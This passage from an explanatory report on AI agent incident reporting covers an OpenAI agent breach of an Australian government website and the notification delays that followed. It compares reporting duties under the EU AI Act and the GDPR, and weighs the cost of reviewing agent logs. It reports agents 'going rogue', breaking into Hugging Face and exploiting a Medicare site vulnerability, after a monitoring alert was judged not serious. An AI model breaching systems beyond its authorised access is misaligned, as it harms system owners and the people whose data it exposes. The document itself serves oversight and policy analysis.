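| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | Word has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI thus knew about the incident by August 12 at the latest, but didn't tell the agency until 29 days later. It found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, so the records had existed since June, but apparently nobody had recognized what they showed. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information.

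The email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for security tips from the public. Others might have found the website's flaw in the meantime. Tony Burke, Australia's cyber security minister, says AI has cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Even if his figure is only roughly right, 29 days is a long time to leave a website's owner uninformed.

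The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the case in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. The review also criticized the government's own procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and not for a novel incident like this one. It recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, including for cases where an agent misbehaves without anyone intending it. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a law that would require AI developers to report serious incidents quickly.

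### Who has to be told

The EU AI Act already contains reporting duties, and they differ in who must report and what sets them off.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) | The national authority | 15 days after becoming aware at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| The deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately after identifying the incident |
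| The developer of one of the riskiest general-purpose models (Article 55) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

All three duties concern "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. An unlawfully biased ranking could count as one once the high-risk duties apply, but the deployer has to identify it as an incident first.

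A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, makes the third deadline more precise. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Counting from August 12, the five days would have ended on August 17, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But a report under the code goes to the AI Office, not to the website's owner. The Act also may not cover such an agent, because it exempts much research and testing before release.

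After the wiki incident, OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behavior. The Next Web objects that the company had signed one. The objection is fair for a break-in like the Medicare case but weaker for the wiki, where agents behaved in ways nobody wanted but may not have caused serious harm. Since September, OpenAI has published incidents under its own framework, beginning with a group of six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October, including two that OpenAI rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

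A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a problem can shorten only the part of the delay that follows. In OpenAI's case, it would have applied to the last 29 days but not the first 54. It also gives a company no reason to look harder for problems. A separate duty to monitor would provide that reason, and Article 26 will impose one on deployers of high-risk systems.

These reports may not reach a business that bought the affected product. Suppose the shop's agent emails one customer's records to another customer. The agent isn't high-risk, so the shop doesn't have to report this under the AI Act. But under the GDPR, it must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the misdirected email shows up only in the vendor's logs, the shop needs a contract that requires the vendor to notify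 a named recipient by a set deadline.

### What the records cost

Reading logs takes far more staff time than storing them. At 300 requests a day, the shop's agent would produce about 54,000 cases in six months. If an employee needs two minutes to review each case, one day's cases take ten hours, which would cancel much of the saving from using an agent. Reviewing 30 cases chosen at random takes one hour. If the agent gets 2% of cases wrong, the employee has a 45% chance of finding at least one error on any given day and a 95% chance over five days, assuming they recognize it. The shop could improve on this by always including refusals of large claims, because mistakes there do the most harm.

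A person can also read a warning and misjudge it. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents it was evaluating. The staff on call investigated and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. An August article in Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know until a week later. The June decision is easy to criticize in hindsight, but false alarms are common. A deployer can rely less on such judgments by deciding in advance which events stop the agent automatically, such as reaching the daily refund limit.

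Good logs also intrude on people's privacy. The refund log contains customers' complaints, which may mention an illness or a divorce. It also shows how fast each employee approves cases and when they take breaks. The GDPR requires the shop to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor them.

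The shop can reduce the intrusion by logging an order number in place of the customer's name, restricting who can open the full text, and deleting that text earlier than the list of actions. Each step makes some later investigations harder. If the shop deletes the text after three months, it can still tell the customer who complains in March that no employee approved the refusal in December, but it can no longer check whether the agent understood the complaint.
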